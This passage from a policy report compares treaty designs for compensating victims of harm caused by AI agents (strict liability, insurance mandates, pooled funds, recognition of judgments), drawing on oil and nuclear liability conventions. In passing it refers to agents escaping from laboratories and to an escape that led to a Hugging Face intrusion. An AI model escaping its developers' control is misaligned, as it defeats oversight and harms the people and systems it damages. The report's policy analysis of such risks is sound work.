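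The HNS Convention, a treaty on chemicals and other hazardous cargo at sea, shows how long even a close copy of the oil system can take. Governments adopted it in 1996 and revised it in 2010. It will enter into force on 29 November 2027, according to the IMO, the UN's shipping agency. Like the oil conventions, it combines strict liability, compulsory insurance and a fund paid for by cargo receivers, with a cap of about $360 million per incident. But it covers more than 2,000 substances, and governments struggled for years to report who received how much of each. Thirteen countries had joined by the end of June 2026, according to the HNS Convention website.

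A treaty that set up a compensation fund for AI would have to specify how to calculate each company's contribution. An oil spill fund can charge by the tonne of oil, which is easy to measure. An AI fund would have to decide whether to charge by revenue, computing power or number of agents, and companies would argue for whichever measure cost them least.

### What made the oil and nuclear systems hold

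The operators of nuclear plants and the registered owners of tankers are few and easy to identify. The developers of the most capable AI models are too, so a treaty could make them liable for the agents they run themselves. Liability is harder to assign when a model's weights are published, because a victim may be unable to prove which model did the damage. In the *Gulfstream* case, the oil pollution fund paid although nobody could name the barge's owner, because it was enough to show that the oil came from a tanker. An AI fund could partly solve the problem in the same way, by paying once a victim proved that an AI agent had caused the loss. This would often be harder to prove than the source of an oil spill, since a skilled human hacker may leave similar traces.

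**Certificates checked at ports.** An AI agent can reach a foreign bank without passing a border post. The nearest equivalent to a port is a point where a developer needs another company's cooperation. A government could forbid businesses to buy agent services that lack an insurance certificate, or require data centres to ask for one before running a very large model. Neither check would stop an agent that escaped from a foreign laboratory, or a copied model running on someone's own computers.

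Port checks aren't fully reliable either. Many ageing tankers that carry sanctioned oil have doubtful insurance. At a November 2025 meeting, the oil fund's director urged members to verify both certificates and insurers, according to Comité Maritime International's *International Maritime Organization. The IOPC Funds*. Several delegations worried that the fund could have to pay more as this fleet grows.

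The oil fund pays only for damage in member countries, which gives countries a strong reason to join. This is especially true for the 38 members that were protected in 2024 without paying, because their companies received no oil that counted towards contributions. The same rule would suit AI well, because a fund can check where a victim lives or where a damaged computer is, even if nobody knows who ran the agent.

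The oil fund collects its money from importers, so it doesn't need the cooperation of the countries that produce the oil or register the ships. An AI fund could follow this precedent by charging a levy on agent services sold to customers in member countries. If those customers spent $50 billion a year, a levy of 0.2 percent would raise $100 million, which equals the expected yearly harm in the worked example without the precaution.

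### Current proposals

No government has proposed an international liability treaty for AI in any detail. The fullest academic discussion is Tran's January 2026 paper on borderless AI harm, which compares the nuclear conventions with vaccine compensation, financial rescues and environmental law. Tran favours some combination of strict liability, pooled funds and shared international risk, but sees rivalry between the United States and China as a serious obstacle and so deliberately does not design an institution.

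Tran's most useful comparison with the nuclear treaties concerns who should be liable. The treaties channel all claims to the plant's operator, whose closest equivalent in AI is the deployer. But a deployer may be a start-up in a poor country, so channelling claims to it could leave victims with nobody able to pay. Channelling them to the developer avoids this problem, but some people will find it unfair. When governments drafted the Paris Convention, Germany and Austria objected that channelling lets other careless parties off. The nuclear treaties also hold an operator liable when terrorists attack its plant. A similar rule for AI would make developers pay when criminals steal or misuse their models, and most courts would be reluctant to impose that rule on their own.

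Tran also describes the no-fault scheme that international organisations set up for Covid-19 vaccines, which could pay people even in war zones and countries with weak courts. But public money is harder to justify for AI, since the public would share the losses while companies kept the profits. Trout's plan for capped, strict and exclusive developer liability would spare the public most of these losses by requiring developers to carry insurance. Trout proposes it for national law, but several countries could adopt it together.

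A June 2026 proposal described by City St George's, a university in London, would instead spread accountability among developers, application builders and users. It would rely on monitoring, certification and incident reports that don't have to wait for international agreement. This is more realistic politically, but many of these companies could not pay their share of a very large loss.

The Council of Europe's convention on AI is a binding treaty that opened for signature in September 2024. Its first signatories included the United States, Britain and the European Union. The treaty requires members to ensure accountability for harm to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to provide effective remedies when AI systems violate human rights. It leaves the liability standard to each country and does not require insurance or create a compensation fund. It also mostly excludes research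 and testing before release, so it might not cover an escape like the one that led to the Hugging Face intrusion.

Britain wants the G20, a group of major economies, to agree to a "Manchester Compact" on AI when Britain chairs the group in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims: human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and beneficial use. None of them concerns liability or compensation, but incident reports and independent checks would help victims prove their claims, and insurers could use them to set premiums. The G20's most recent statement on AI, *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), opens with the technology's promise for industry, competitiveness and growth, which suggests that Britain will have to work hard to interest the group in paying for disasters.

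### Four designs compared

Governments could agree on a minimum standard of liability, recognise one another's court judgments, make insurance a condition of selling in their markets, or create a compensation fund that developers pay for. The table applies each option to the developer with $10 billion in assets, assuming every country takes part and insurance premiums reflect the risk.

| Design | Money for victims of the $100 billion disaster | Developer's yearly saving from the precaution |
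|---|---|---|
| Strict liability as a minimum standard | $10 billion | $8 million |
| Mutual recognition of judgments | $10 billion | $8 million |
| $2 billion of compulsory insurance | $12 billion | $9.6 million |
| $1 billion fund with a flat levy | $11 billion | $8 million |
| Fund for the whole shortfall, with a levy that follows the risk | $100 billion | $80 million |

A minimum standard would stop countries from using weaker rules to attract developers, but it has to be kept up to date. The liability limits for tanker owners last rose in 2003, and inflation has reduced their real value since. Recognising foreign judgments would let foreign victims share in what is left of this developer's assets, but it would not change the developer's behaviour, because claims at home are enough to bankrupt it.

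Recognition matters much more for a developer that could pay the full $100 billion. When half the loss falls abroad and foreign victims can collect only 20 percent of their losses, that developer does not buy the precaution. If a treaty let them collect 80 percent, the developer would expect to pay $90 billion for the loss and would buy the precaution.

The 2019 Hague Judgments Convention is a start, but it is poorly suited to harm caused by AI agents. For most injury claims, it requires members to enforce a foreign judgment only if the act that directly caused the harm took place in the country of the court that issued the judgment. A developer could argue that it made its mistakes in California, wherever the victims were. This rule covers only physical injury and damage to tangible property, so it would not help a bank whose records an agent had wiped. The United States has signed the treaty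 but not ratified it.

Requiring insurance for market access is the easiest design to start with, because one large market can impose it alone. An international agreement would let a developer use the same insurance certificate in every member country, as a tanker does, instead of buying separate cover for each. Members should also let victims claim directly from the insurer, so that they don't have to pursue a foreign developer's assets. As with national mandates, the main limitation is that insurers don't yet sell enough cover for the largest losses.

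Only the fund that covers the whole shortfall gives this developer enough reason to buy the precaution, and it is by far the hardest to create. Like a national fund of that size, it would need public credit. If developers repaid the $90 billion over 30 years, they would owe $3 billion a year before interest. The levy would also need to fall when a developer made its agents safer, and no existing fund adjusts its levy this way. The oil fund charges by the tonne and the nuclear fund mainly by reactor capacity. An AI fund would need inspectors whose judgment all its members trusted, and those inspectors could eventually use the standards that Britain wants to develop for the Manchester Compact.

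### What each country stands to gain

The United States is home to OpenAI, Anthropic and several other leading developers, so its companies would face many of the claims. The country has tended to join liability treaties that protect its exporters. It belongs to the supplementary nuclear convention, which keeps foreign victims from suing American reactor suppliers, but it is only an observer at the oil fund. After the *Exxon Valdez* spill in 1989, Congress passed its own law with higher limits and let states go further. The United States would be most likely to support an AI treaty that had a low liability cap and protected its companies from foreign courts, but those terms would also give developers less reason to take precautions. The chance to collect compensation from Chinese developers whose agents harm Americans might be a better inducement to join.

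The European Union has a large market, many potential victims and fewer leading developers than the United States, so it would gain if American courts had to enforce European judgments. It is also the most plausible candidate to make insurance compulsory first. But it would first have to persuade its member governments, as the withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive showed.

China belongs to none of the nuclear liability conventions, and within China the oil fund covers only Hong Kong. But China has joined the Space Liability Convention, under which governments settle claims between themselves, without foreign courts. It might find a similar arrangement for AI more acceptable than private lawsuits. Chinese AI developers publish many of their models' weights and would resist paying for harm that others cause with the copies. But they want foreign customers, which gives importing countries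 some influence over them.

Countries that only import AI have the most to gain. Under rules like the oil fund's, they could sue at home and receive compensation even if nobody found the company responsible. Small importers have little leverage alone, so they would do better to act together. Companies in India, Japan, South Korea and Italy received 44 percent of the oil on which the oil fund based its contributions for 2024, and an AI fund could also start with a few large importers. If its members accounted for 40 percent of the expected harm and required full insurance for that share, a developer that cut the risk as much as the precaution in the worked example does would save $32 million a year. It would buy a safeguard with that effect for $30 million, but still not for $60 million.
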